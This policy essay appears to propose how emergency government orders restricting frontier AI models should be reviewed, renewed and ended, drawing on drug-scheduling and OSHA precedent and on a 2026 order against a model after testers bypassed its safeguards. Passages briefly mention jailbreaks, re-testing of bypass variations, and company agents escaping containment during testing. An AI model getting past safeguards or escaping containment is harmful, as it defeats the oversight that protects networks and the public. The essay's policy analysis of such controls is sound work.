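- The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any attack that beats the promised level of security, even an impractical one.
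- Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories.

Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take down important systems. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) also found experts who warned against panic but still wanted businesses to change algorithms quickly.

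Officials had a reason to be vague. Confirming that a particular algorithm has a flaw would show a foreign laboratory where to point its own models and make the search more attractive. But defenders can't replace an algorithm without knowing which one it is, and instructions for replacing it reveal which one is flawed. By December 4, anyone could read Valsorda's inference. Attackers could act on a good guess, but a hospital or a bank would have trouble using one to justify an expensive upgrade.

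It would probably have been better to name the affected families on December 2 and keep only the attacks secret. This would have followed coordinated disclosure as closely as the problem allows. Waiting quietly for a fix was not a good alternative, because thousands of organizations have to make the change, and an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later.

### The NSA's request to pause

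The NSA also asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and all three did, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to one source, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

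Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. Their concern is serious because a half-finished attack on a widely used cipher would be valuable to a thief, and the companies guard the work themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such research proceeds, though he called encryption something of a special case.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts keeping dangerous results secret but opposes slowing the research that finds them. Goldwasser, a cryptographer, argues that people trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it, and that nobody can assume dangerous discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. If a foreign team finds a weakness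 while American researchers are on hold, defenders will learn about it late.

Both sides may be right about different kinds of work. Measuring how close a model is to breaking a cipher, and testing replacement ciphers, mostly helps defenders. Using enormous computing power to complete a working attack creates something worth stealing. A written order could allow the measurement and testing but restrict work on completing an attack. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether the NSA's request made this distinction.

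An informal request has advantages. An official can make it by phone, before anyone has drafted a finding or settled which law applies. This one also stayed secret for months, which a Federal Register notice could not have done. It may have reached research that no current emergency power covers. Section 8, for example, requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and officials would have struggled to claim one while announcing that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

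Without a formal notice, the companies and the public have no fixed account of what the government asked for. A formal notice would specify the legal authority, the reasons, the work covered, the companies bound and whether a company may refuse. The exclusivity clause in Section 8 wouldn't help much, because it bars other federal *restrictions* based on catastrophic risk, and officials could say that a company that agreed to pause was never restricted.

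The gap will matter more if the NSA takes further measures. Reuters reported that the agency was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial AI users can do and a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Because the NSA breaks codes, it may sometimes prefer that a weakness stay unfixed, so its reasons need outside review more than most agencies' do. Soghoian wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak, and wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government.

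The practice also seems to extend beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compares the NSA's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime", though he considers its handling of the encryption problem smart. Companies volunteered these findings, and may volunteer fewer if each report can lead to an open-ended pause they can't discuss.

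Officials could keep most of the speed and secrecy by telephoning the company first and sending a confidential letter within, say, three days. The letter would state what they want stopped, why, under what authority if any, and whether the company may refuse. They would put a copy in a sealed file that someone outside the agency can open.

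## Review by hearing, courts and Congress

Whoever reviews that sealed file also needs the power to act on its contents. Congress barred courts from reviewing a temporary drug order while it is in force, so nobody outside the executive branch has that power over the order directly. Criminal defendants got judges to examine the orders anyway, and some of the first to do so won.

### The early prosecutions

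The Attorney General delegated his powers under the 1970 drug law to the DEA in 1973. Congress created the temporary scheduling power 11 years later, and the DEA began using it without a new delegation. The government lost several convictions because of this oversight.

William Spain pleaded guilty to possessing MDMA with intent to distribute it and received a two-year prison sentence, but he kept the right to appeal. Three judges on the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed his conviction in *United States v. Spain* (1987). They held that the 1973 delegation didn't cover the new emergency scheduling power because it worked so differently, with no hearing and no binding advice from health officials. They also found that the DEA had never issued a proper order against MDMA. The agency had included the order in its May 1985 notice instead of waiting 30 days after the notice to issue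 it.

According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Emerson* (1988), another appeals court rejected the MDMA order for that second reason alone. The Ninth Circuit overturned three more MDMA convictions because of the missing delegation. It cites *United States v. Hovey* (1987), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, as following *Spain*. *Hovey* concerned a man who had received two consecutive nine-year sentences for offenses involving 3-methylfentanyl.

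The Attorney General corrected the mistake in July 1987 with a new delegation. None of these rulings meant that the drugs were safe. *Spain* came two years after the MDMA order, and a seller who obeyed the order could not have gotten a court to review it sooner. Congress could prevent a similar dispute over AI by stating in the law who may sign an order when the responsible official is away.

### *Touby v. United States*

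In *United States v. Widdowson* (1990), the Tenth Circuit went further and held the emergency power itself unconstitutional. The judges wrote that the Attorney General could put a substance as harmless as aspirin in Schedule I and nobody could challenge him. They also worried that someone could spend nearly 18 months in prison over a drug that the government later decided not to control.

Seven months later, the U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter in the government's favor in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Prosecutors had charged Daniel and Lyrissa Touby with making "Euphoria", a stimulant then under a temporary order, after DEA agents with a search warrant found a working drug laboratory in their home. According to the Court's transcript of the hearing, the couple's lawyer began by saying that the law gave the Attorney General "unchecked power".

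The Toubys mainly argued that Congress had handed over too much of its lawmaking power. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which can let officials fill in the details only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Toubys conceded that "imminent hazard to the public safety" was such a principle, but argued that Congress had to give more specific guidance when an official's decision creates a crime.

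The justices unanimously rejected the challenge. They did not decide whether Congress must give more guidance when it lets an official make something a crime, because they found that the law set enough limits either way. The Attorney General had to give notice and consider both the three factors and any comments from the health department. He also had to find that the drug met the ordinary test for Schedule I. The judges in *Spain* and *Emerson* had thought the emergency route did not require that finding.

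The Toubys also objected that the country's chief prosecutor should not define the crimes he prosecutes. The Court answered that the separation of powers concerns how power is divided among the three branches, and that Congress may choose which executive official holds a given power. So a law that lets one Cabinet secretary restrict AI models without a colleague's agreement would probably survive the same objection.

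The Court reasoned that the bar on court review only postponed challenges, for up to 18 months, until there was a permanent order that courts could review. In the meantime, a defendant could attack the temporary order as a defense to prosecution. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, wrote separately that the Constitution required this defense.

The DEA's temporary orders can now last twice as long, so a challenge may have to wait three years.

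Marshall's point could be a problem for Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill. It allows ordinary court review only after a final order. If the Secretary of Commerce lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court decides whether the evidence justified it. Someone charged with violating the provisional order might be unable to argue that it was unlawful.

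### One named company

The defense that *Touby* preserved is of little use to an AI developer. A drug maker who breaks an order in secret can contest it if the police catch him, but a large company would have to defy the order openly to get a hearing. Few boards would do that, because the company's executives could go to prison and the company would face heavy daily penalties under Section 8.

Delay also costs a company more. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months of GPT-6 Astra, so a model may be out of date by the time a court rules on it a year or two later. An order against a named developer can immediately take away most of its business, and customers who move to a rival may not return.

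The constitutional guarantee of due process is more demanding when the government takes something from a particular person or company. Mark and Scher describe the usual test, in which courts weigh three things:

1. the importance of what the person stands to lose;
2. the risk of a mistake, and how much another safeguard would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the burden of that safeguard.

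In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. But the Court has let officials seize diseased food, and enemy property in wartime, before giving the owners a hearing. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the same for an AI model that poses an imminent danger.

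That is a good reason to act before holding a hearing, but it does little to justify a long delay afterward. Once the model is offline, the government has much less reason to avoid a hearing, and the company's losses grow every day.

A named company may also suspect retaliation. The Cato Institute considers that risk especially high for AI, because people use it to create expressive content. A company could claim that officials had irrationally treated it worse than others in the same position. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim from a homeowner whose village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for a water connection but asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. Mark and Scher doubt that AI developers would often win such claims, provided regulators document their reasons. A developer would have no chance without seeing how officials had treated its rivals.

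Section 8's exception for constitutional claims covers only challenges to the law itself or to the Secretary's authority under it. It does not cover a company's claim that officials used the law to punish it for its opinions. *Emerson* would help such a company, because the judges refused to assume that a general bar on review covered constitutional claims. But Section 8 limits review more explicitly than the drug law does, so Congress should add retaliation claims to the exceptions.

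### Is blocking a model a prior restraint?

A prior restraint blocks expression in advance instead of punishing it afterward. American courts distrust such restraints because the public never gets to judge what the government suppressed.

The free-speech objection arises because a language model produces text. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect what people write with a model as human speech, and the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. An order that takes a model offline prevents millions of conversations, nearly all of them harmless. Even a milder order to retrain the model could change what it says about unrelated subjects, since developers don't fully understand the side effects of training.

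One reply in defense of an order is that weights are instructions to a machine. In the 1990s, a federal appeals court protected an academic's encryption program as speech because researchers used its source code to exchange ideas, but the court declined to extend that reasoning to code that only machines read. On this argument, weights are like machine-only code because nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers individually. But the encryption ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't answer the objection based on users' interest in the model's answers.

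The better reply is that an order can target what software does, regardless of the ideas it expresses. Courts have upheld limits on files for printing guns and on the export of software that simulates nuclear reactions. The government generally has to show that such limits are substantially related to an important interest, and preventing cyberattacks is surely an important interest.

If an order targets particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, the government has to show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is hard but possible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organizations, without proof that either was about to attack the United States.

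These replies work well for a filter on hacking requests but less well for a complete shutdown, because a judge would ask why the filter was not enough. They would be even weaker if officials called a model dangerous because it was too persuasive. If officials forbade a company to discuss an order at all, they would be restraining speech directly and face a much harder test.

Courts can accept a licensing system that restricts speech if its standards are clear, its decisions are prompt, court review is available and the government must justify a refusal. Section 8 is a reasonable attempt at the first two, and it puts the burden on the Secretary at the department's own hearing. Its weak point is the lack of ordinary court review during the provisional stage, so earlier review would make an order easier to defend.

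### Major questions and deference

Courts can also ask whether Congress gave the official this power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide something of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal, because the EPA's general power to set emission standards didn't clearly extend that far.

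Two years later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court ended judges' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. They now decide for themselves what the law means. They can still give weight to the agency's view, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it has been.

Nine months before the Fable order, Mark and Scher had no doubt that approving AI models was a major question, and they concluded that no existing agency had the authority to approve them. The June order looks vulnerable on both grounds, given its reliance on export law and Commerce's earlier opinions on remote use. A judge who reached those questions would have had little reason to defer.

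Section 8 largely solves the problem of authority by stating the power expressly. Judges would still decide what phrases such as "publicly available" and "in substantial part" mean. But because *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of laws, judges could continue to defer to officials on factual matters, such as how well a model can hack.

The older limit on Congress delegating its lawmaking power remains weak. Balser (2024), in *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)*, notes that the Supreme Court recently declined to hear a challenge to the main workplace-safety law on this ground. A definition as detailed as Section 8's would probably pass the *Touby* test.

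### Emergency workplace standards

That workplace-safety law contains an emergency power that courts can review immediately. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, can issue an emergency temporary standard if workers face a "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect on publication, without advance notice or public comment, and OSHA is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months. Anyone it harms has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. It stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

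The Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022) lists all 11 that OSHA had issued:

| Result | Emergency standards |
|---|---|
| No challenge | Asbestos (1971), vinyl chloride (1974), the pesticide DBCP (1977) |
| Court refused to suspend it | Acrylonitrile (1978) |
| Court struck down part | Fourteen carcinogens (1973), with 12 upheld |
| Court suspended or struck down all of it | Farm pesticides (1973), diving (1976), benzene (1977), asbestos (1983), COVID-19 vaccination and testing (2021) |
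| OSHA withdrew it after a challenge | COVID-19 in health care (2021) |

Opponents challenged eight of the 11, and courts completely blocked five. The text of the same report gives the number blocked as four, apparently because it relies on a 1985 article.

The asbestos case shows how much proof judges can demand. OSHA estimated that its 1983 emergency standard would prevent 80 deaths from six months of exposure. The court agreed that the agency should judge how grave a danger is, but found too little support for the estimate. It also thought OSHA could have enforced its existing rules on respirators. After losing the case, OSHA did not issue another emergency standard for more than 37 years.

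The courts probably helped discourage OSHA from issuing emergency standards, but the agency still issued six in the decade after its first partial defeat in 1973. It also had other reasons to hold back. In 2006, unions asked for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavoring linked to severe lung disease. OSHA later told GAO that it might have been able to show a grave danger, but that food companies were already removing the chemical, which made the standard harder to justify as necessary.

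Without emergency standards, workers depended on OSHA's ordinary process, which took an average of seven years and nine months to complete a major standard between 1981 and 2010.

Courts reversed the status of the vaccination standard three times in ten weeks. The standard covered about 84 million workers, according to midpage's *NFIB v. OSHA*. OSHA published it on November 5, 2021, and an appeals court in the South suspended it the next day. Opponents and supporters had filed cases all over the country, so a judicial panel assigned them all to one randomly chosen court. That court revived the standard on December 17, and the Supreme Court suspended it again on January 13. Section 8 avoids such reversals by sending every case to one court in Washington.

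For AI, the standard of proof is a bigger worry than speed. OSHA had decades of medical evidence about asbestos and still failed to persuade the judges. No official could estimate deaths from a new hacking capability nearly as well as OSHA could estimate deaths from asbestos. If courts demanded that kind of proof in the first two weeks, they would block almost every AI order, including the justified ones.

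### Comparing the designs

Most checks need not delay the start of an order, because officials can act first and face review afterward. The delays below are estimates.

| Check | What it adds | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt hearing | The developer can correct factual mistakes and propose a narrower limit | None before the order; about a week to a decision |
| Burden of proof on the government | Officials have to assemble their evidence before they act | Hours for existing test results; weeks if the law demands new tests |
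| Specialist court | An independent judge with relevant experience | None if the judge rules afterward; a day or more if the order needs advance approval |
| Sealed evidence | The judge can examine secret intelligence | Days with lawyers who already hold security clearances; otherwise weeks or months |
| Technical adviser | Someone independent can repeat a disputed test | One to several days |
| Reports to Congress | Lawmakers can see patterns across orders | None |

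A hearing inside the department is the quickest check but the least independent. Borrowing a hearing officer from another agency would add little time, and that officer would have less reason to protect the Secretary.

A new specialist court would probably hear too few cases to become expert, and it might grow close to the officials who appear before it. Congress could instead name several existing federal judges in Washington in advance and give them security clearances and training. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews secret surveillance requests, offers a precedent for letting the government act before a court approves. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance and then apply for the court's approval within seven days.

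Sealed evidence is hard for a company to answer because the company can't see it. But if officials can't seal evidence, they may drop a justified order or give a less honest reason for it. Mark and Scher note that the government often forgoes leak prosecutions to avoid exposing more secrets at trial. A lawyer with a security clearance could challenge the evidence on the company's behalf, and the company should get a summary that its engineers can use.

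Technical advisers would help most in disputes like the one over Fable, where Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same thing. A judge can't settle that by reading statements from both sides, but an adviser could test it in an afternoon by running the prompts on several models. Finding a neutral adviser is harder, since many experts work for a developer or one of its rivals. The court should keep a list of experts who have disclosed their interests.

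Congress is poorly placed to decide whether one model is dangerous. There is no sign, for instance, that the House members' letter in June helped to end the Fable order. Congress could better use reports to check whether one company receives all the orders while its rivals receive private warnings. Those reports would have to include informal requests, such as the NSA's pause on cryptography research, which the reports under Section 8 would not cover.

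### A two-week limit, and the case against it

The best combination would let an order take effect immediately and give the developer the evidence at the same time. An outside hearing officer would rule by day 7 and, if the developer appealed, a designated judge would rule by day 14. The restriction would stay in place during those two weeks because most of the work would fall on lawyers and testers.

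The judge would need to ask only whether the official had legal authority, whether the evidence gave a reasonable basis for the finding, whether a narrower limit would plainly have worked, and whether officials had singled out the company for an improper reason. The judge should not have to decide how likely a catastrophe is. The government should bear the burden of proof on each question. When it seeks a renewal, it should meet a higher standard of proof, because it has had time to run more tests.

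There is a serious case for less review. Wrongly lifting an order may allow a disaster, which is worse than the mostly financial harm to a company from wrongly keeping the order for a few weeks. Lawsuits take up the time of the few officials who understand the danger, and they can reveal how an attack works. The OSHA record suggests that an agency may stop acting if it expects to lose in court. Short orders also limit the damage from mistakes, even without review by judges. In June, a customer sued Commerce on day 11 of an order, and the order had ended a week later.

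A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a mistaken order costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day, and one order in four is mistaken. Moving the first real review from day 45, when a provisional order under Section 8 runs out, to day 14 would prevent up to 31 days of losses on each mistaken order, or up to $155 million per order averaged over all orders. Suppose also that each justified order, if it stays in place, removes a 3 percent chance of a $50 billion attack, an expected loss of $1.5 billion. Early review would then do more harm than good if judges wrongly lifted more than about 14 percent of the justified orders.

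Judges might well exceed that rate if they had to find strong proof of a coming attack, but probably not if they asked only the narrower questions. The law could reduce the risk further by requiring them to narrow a flawed order where possible instead of canceling it, and to keep any canceled order in force for another 72 hours so that the government can appeal.

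## Setting the end date and the path to a lasting rule

An order can outlast the reasons for it, even if it survives a hearing and a court case. A sunset is the date on which an order ends unless officials lawfully renew it. It limits the damage from a mistaken order, which can end this way even if nobody proves it wrong. The sunset also gives officials a deadline. If they want to keep the restriction, they have to justify it again or finish a lasting rule by that date.

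An early end date helps limit mistakes, but a proper review needs time for testing, drafting and public comment. An AI law could serve both purposes by setting short periods within a longer overall limit.

### How end dates fail

An interim order may be renewed out of habit, because officials take less risk by signing another renewal than by letting the order end. Congress behaved much the same way when it kept extending the fentanyl class order. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires a new finding for each renewal, but the U.S. House text gives the developer a departmental hearing only on a provisional order. A developer that thought the Secretary had simply reused the old finding would have to go to court.

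**An order could lapse while the danger remains.** The DEA once let a temporary ban expire seven months before the permanent one was ready. Under Section 8, a missed deadline could be harder to repair. The Secretary can renew a final order only before it lapses. After that, if the danger had not changed, the bar on repeat provisional orders would prevent the Secretary from restricting it again. Congress could fix this by allowing one 14-day grace period per order.

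The U.S. Code doesn't expressly stop the DEA from issuing a second temporary order on a drug after the first expires, though a court might read the time limit that way. Section 8 does restrict repeat orders, but officials could argue that each new version of a model is a new case. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September, and Fable 5.2 by early December. A new order on each version could restart the time limit every three months. The law should instead count the total time a company has been restricted for the same capability, regardless of the model's name or which law officials use.

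### One order on three calendars

Suppose testers get past the safeguards on a public model and use it to break into a defended network. Day 0 is when officials are ready to act. The table shows what could happen under the drug law's timetable, Section 8 and the dates of the June 2026 order.

| Day | Section 811(h) | Section 8 | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Officials publish a notice; the model stays public | Provisional order takes effect | Order takes effect |
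| 14 | Waiting period | Provisional order in force | Some partners regain access |
| 18 | Waiting period | Provisional order in force | Order ends |
| 30 | Earliest start of the ban | Provisional order in force | – |
| 45 | Ban in force | Final order must replace the provisional one | – |
| 135 | Ban in force | Final order ends unless renewed | – |
| 760 | Ban ends unless extended | Seventh renewal in force, to day 765 | – |
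| 1,125 | Last possible day | Eleventh renewal ends; a twelfth is possible | – |

The drug calendar adds the two-year ban and the possible extra year to the 30-day wait. A leap year would add a day.

The Section 8 calendar assumes that the Secretary skips advance notice and that the provisional order lasts the full 45 days. That would happen if, for example, the developer asked for a hearing on day 8 and the Secretary ruled on day 38. The final order then runs for 90 days, and each renewal adds up to 90 more. The sixth renewal ends on day 675 and the seventh on day 765, so it takes seven renewals to pass two years.

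This count starts each renewal when the previous period ends, which is the natural reading of the bill's phrase "successive periods". If the developer never asked for a hearing, the Secretary could issue the final order as early as day 11. Passing two years would still take seven renewals, and the seventh would end only one day past that mark.

The June order was by far the shortest of the three, but it had no end date and could have continued if the talks had failed.

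### What to finish by each date

An end date forces a decision only if officials must finish specific work before it. Section 8 sets most of the early dates below, but it does not specify most of the work, and it sets no limit at day 405.

| By day | Work | If officials miss the date |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Give the developer the evidence and a hearing; restore access for vetted defenders | A judge can narrow the order |
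| 45 | Have a second team repeat the test on the version people actually use; compare it with other available models | No final order |
| 135 | Test the developer's fix; publish a proposed rule or explain why none is needed | No renewal |
| 225 | Collect public comments and repeat the tests | No second renewal |
| 405 | Finish the rule | The order ends unless Congress extends it |

The testing should fit easily, since a model can attempt a simulated break-in within hours or days, but drafting the rule will be harder. OSHA took almost eight years on average to complete a major workplace standard, so nine months from proposal to final rule is ambitious. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act evidently think an agency can move faster. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill gives the Under Secretary for AI Security 180 days to complete each of three sets of rules.

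The deadline for the proposal may matter more than the deadline for the final rule. The DEA left its proposal on the cannabinoid CUMYL-PEGACLONE until the day before the temporary order would have expired. Requiring the proposal by day 135 would prevent officials from leaving the whole task to the end.

### How soon others catch up

Officials also have to consider how long restricting one company can keep a capability scarce. Rival companies may match the capability sooner, but scarcity ends at the latest when a model that has it is released with open weights, because no later order can recall them.

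*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds, for each leading open model, the first day a public closed model scored at least as high on a general index. On December 3, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when the model's weights came out on November 4, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears.

Other general estimates are similar. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, reported an average lag of four months since January. *Open-weight models*, a list of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025.

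Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in hacking. Lee and Barry (2026) put the lag at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In the summer, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the best open model four months behind on 70 short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. These estimates used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has started to widen again.

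An order can still gain some time. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was probably the best open model for hacking at that point but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The lag starts at the closed model's public release, so officials should subtract the time the model has already been available. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the June order arrived, which left almost all of the six or seven months. An order on GPT-6 Astra issued the day AISI published its Zero Energy results would have had only about four months left. Officials who act before release have more time, because companies may reach a capability privately long before the public sees it.

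### If the June order had lasted two years

A two-year order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have run until June 2028, but some of the capability spread within two months. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gave Mythos 5's score as 83.8 percent.

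Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and GLM-5.3 was much weaker at the rest. In a six-hour test of building attacks, it completed 130 tasks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. Z.ai also gave access only to selected security partners at first. But by October, Lee and Barry ranked GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model for hacking.

On November 4, day 145 of this hypothetical order, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's general index. Fable 5 might have kept its lead in hacking until about the end of the year. For roughly its last 17 months, the order would have restrained Anthropic while people elsewhere could run a comparable model without any company monitoring its use.

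This argument applies to orders that limit who can use a model. It is much weaker for an order that requires a company to contain its own agents during testing. If those agents keep escaping, containing them reduces the danger however capable other companies' models are.

### Using the time to strengthen defenses

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. An order that outlasts the lag can still be worthwhile if those defenders used the time to fix weaknesses that attackers would have exploited.

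Faster updates are an obvious place to start. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If browser makers delivered fixes sooner after publishing them, they would reduce this danger from every model, including those no American order can reach.

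eWeek reported that Z.ai had documented 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to check and repair such flaws one by one. An order should therefore come with a defense plan listing the vetted teams that can use the restricted model, the systems they will repair first and who will pay. At each renewal, officials should report how many of the repairs have reached users. If hardly any have, renewing the order for another 90 days may only postpone the same attacks.

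### Fixed dates and rescission conditions

A fixed end date works even if the developer and the government agree on nothing, but it doesn't change with what happens in the meantime. If the developer repairs its model on day 10, a 45-day order with only a fixed end date still keeps the model offline until day 45.

A rescission condition solves that problem if someone can tell when the company has met it. In June, officials reportedly wanted safeguards that were impossible to bypass, and nobody could have confirmed that the company had met that condition. A useful condition would specify the test, who runs it and the score needed to pass.

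CAISI might have tried 299 variations of the bypass Amazon found on the repaired model. If the new filter still let through one attempt in 100 and the attempts were independent, the chance of all 299 failing would be less than 5 percent. Seeing all of them fail would therefore be decent evidence that the filter blocks more than 99 percent of such attempts, the figure Anthropic reported for its repair. Because real attempts aren't fully independent, a skilled team should also get a fixed amount of time, perhaps 200 hours, to try to obtain the same attack code some other way.

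Under Section 8, a developer that applied on day 10 might wait 14 days for a decision. By day 24, the order would have lasted almost a week longer than the June order. If government testers have already confirmed the fix, three days should be enough to decide.

A second condition could cover changes outside the company by ending the order if a model that anyone can download passed the test that had justified the restriction. Freeing one dangerous model because another had appeared may seem perverse, and the restricted model might still be cheaper, faster or easier to use. The Secretary should therefore be able to keep the order by showing that the restricted model still adds substantial risk, but the open model's arrival should trigger a review within days.

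The conditions should only shorten an order, never extend it. If a developer has not met them by the end date, officials should have to justify a renewal in the usual way.

### Rules for renewal

A renewal should be based on tests from the previous 30 days. The testers should test the model's current version with its current safeguards and run the same tasks on the best open model then available. Section 8 already requires a finding based on present facts, but it sets no limit on how old the tests can be. The developer should also get a hearing before each renewal.

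The standard of proof should rise as the limits are renewed. A reasonable basis is enough for the first weeks, when little evidence exists. For the first renewal, officials should have to show that their finding is more likely than not correct. For later renewals, they should need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard that courts use in some civil cases. Section 8 doesn't raise the standard from one renewal to the next.

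One objection to a higher burden of proof is that a danger doesn't shrink just because the order is a year old, and a successful order may leave officials with no attacks to cite. The higher burden should therefore apply only to facts officials can test, such as whether the model still has the capability, whether the public could access it and whether other available models lack it. Those facts become easier to establish with time. Officials should explain their forecast of an attack but not have to prove it to the same standard.

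Finally, the order should have a cap of about three renewals, which would end it on day 405. That is roughly twice the current lag in hacking and leaves nine months to turn a proposal into a rule. Only Congress should be able to exceed the cap. The three-year limit on a temporary export classification is much weaker, because the head of BIS can extend it.

If Congress is deadlocked, any cap could end a restriction with no rule to replace it, even when the model could help people make a biological weapon. Congress might reasonably set a longer cap for that kind of danger, since human bodies can't be patched like software. But a cap that Congress can extend doesn't guarantee that the restriction will end, as its repeated extensions of the fentanyl order show. Officials should have to send Congress the latest test results, the cost of the order and the draft rule 60 days before the cap, so that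 members aren't voting on the last day with only a warning to go on.

### Three ways out

**Lifting the order.** The simplest way to end the restriction is for officials to lift it because the developer has fixed the model or the original finding was wrong. They should say which, so that other companies can learn what fixes work or testers can learn what mistakes to avoid. If an order lapses instead, Section 8 requires the Secretary to explain the lapse to the congressional committees within seven days, but not to the public. Congress should require the Secretary to publish that explanation, as the bill does when the Secretary lifts an order.

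If several companies' models have the capability, a permanent general rule makes more sense than a series of orders. The FRONTIER Act partly provides for such a rule. It lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for the safety plans that developers must write and follow, and it requires a review of those requirements at least once a year. After an emergency order on hacking, the Under Secretary could require every plan to include a specific hacking test and protections for any model that passes it.

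The plans are compulsory only for companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. An emergency order can apply to a smaller developer, so the permanent rule could leave out the company whose model prompted the order. The bill also doesn't require anyone to start a rulemaking after an order. Congress could copy the drug law by allowing renewals only while a proceeding is pending and ending the order when the proceeding ends, whatever the result.

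Companies and officials could also agree on a standard for how strong a model's safeguards must be. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could become part of that standard. Anthropic proposes to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

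A standard can change faster than a regulation, but this one is voluntary, and the companies writing it would have to follow it, so they have an interest in rating their own failures as minor. Independent testers should help set the levels, and the same levels should apply to every company. Anthropic itself wants the eventual rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers".

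The promises a company makes to get an order lifted need an end date too. Anthropic's published list of its June commitments to the government gives no expiration date for them. Some may deserve to be permanent, but Congress should impose those on all developers by law. Otherwise an 18-day order can leave one company with obligations that last for years.
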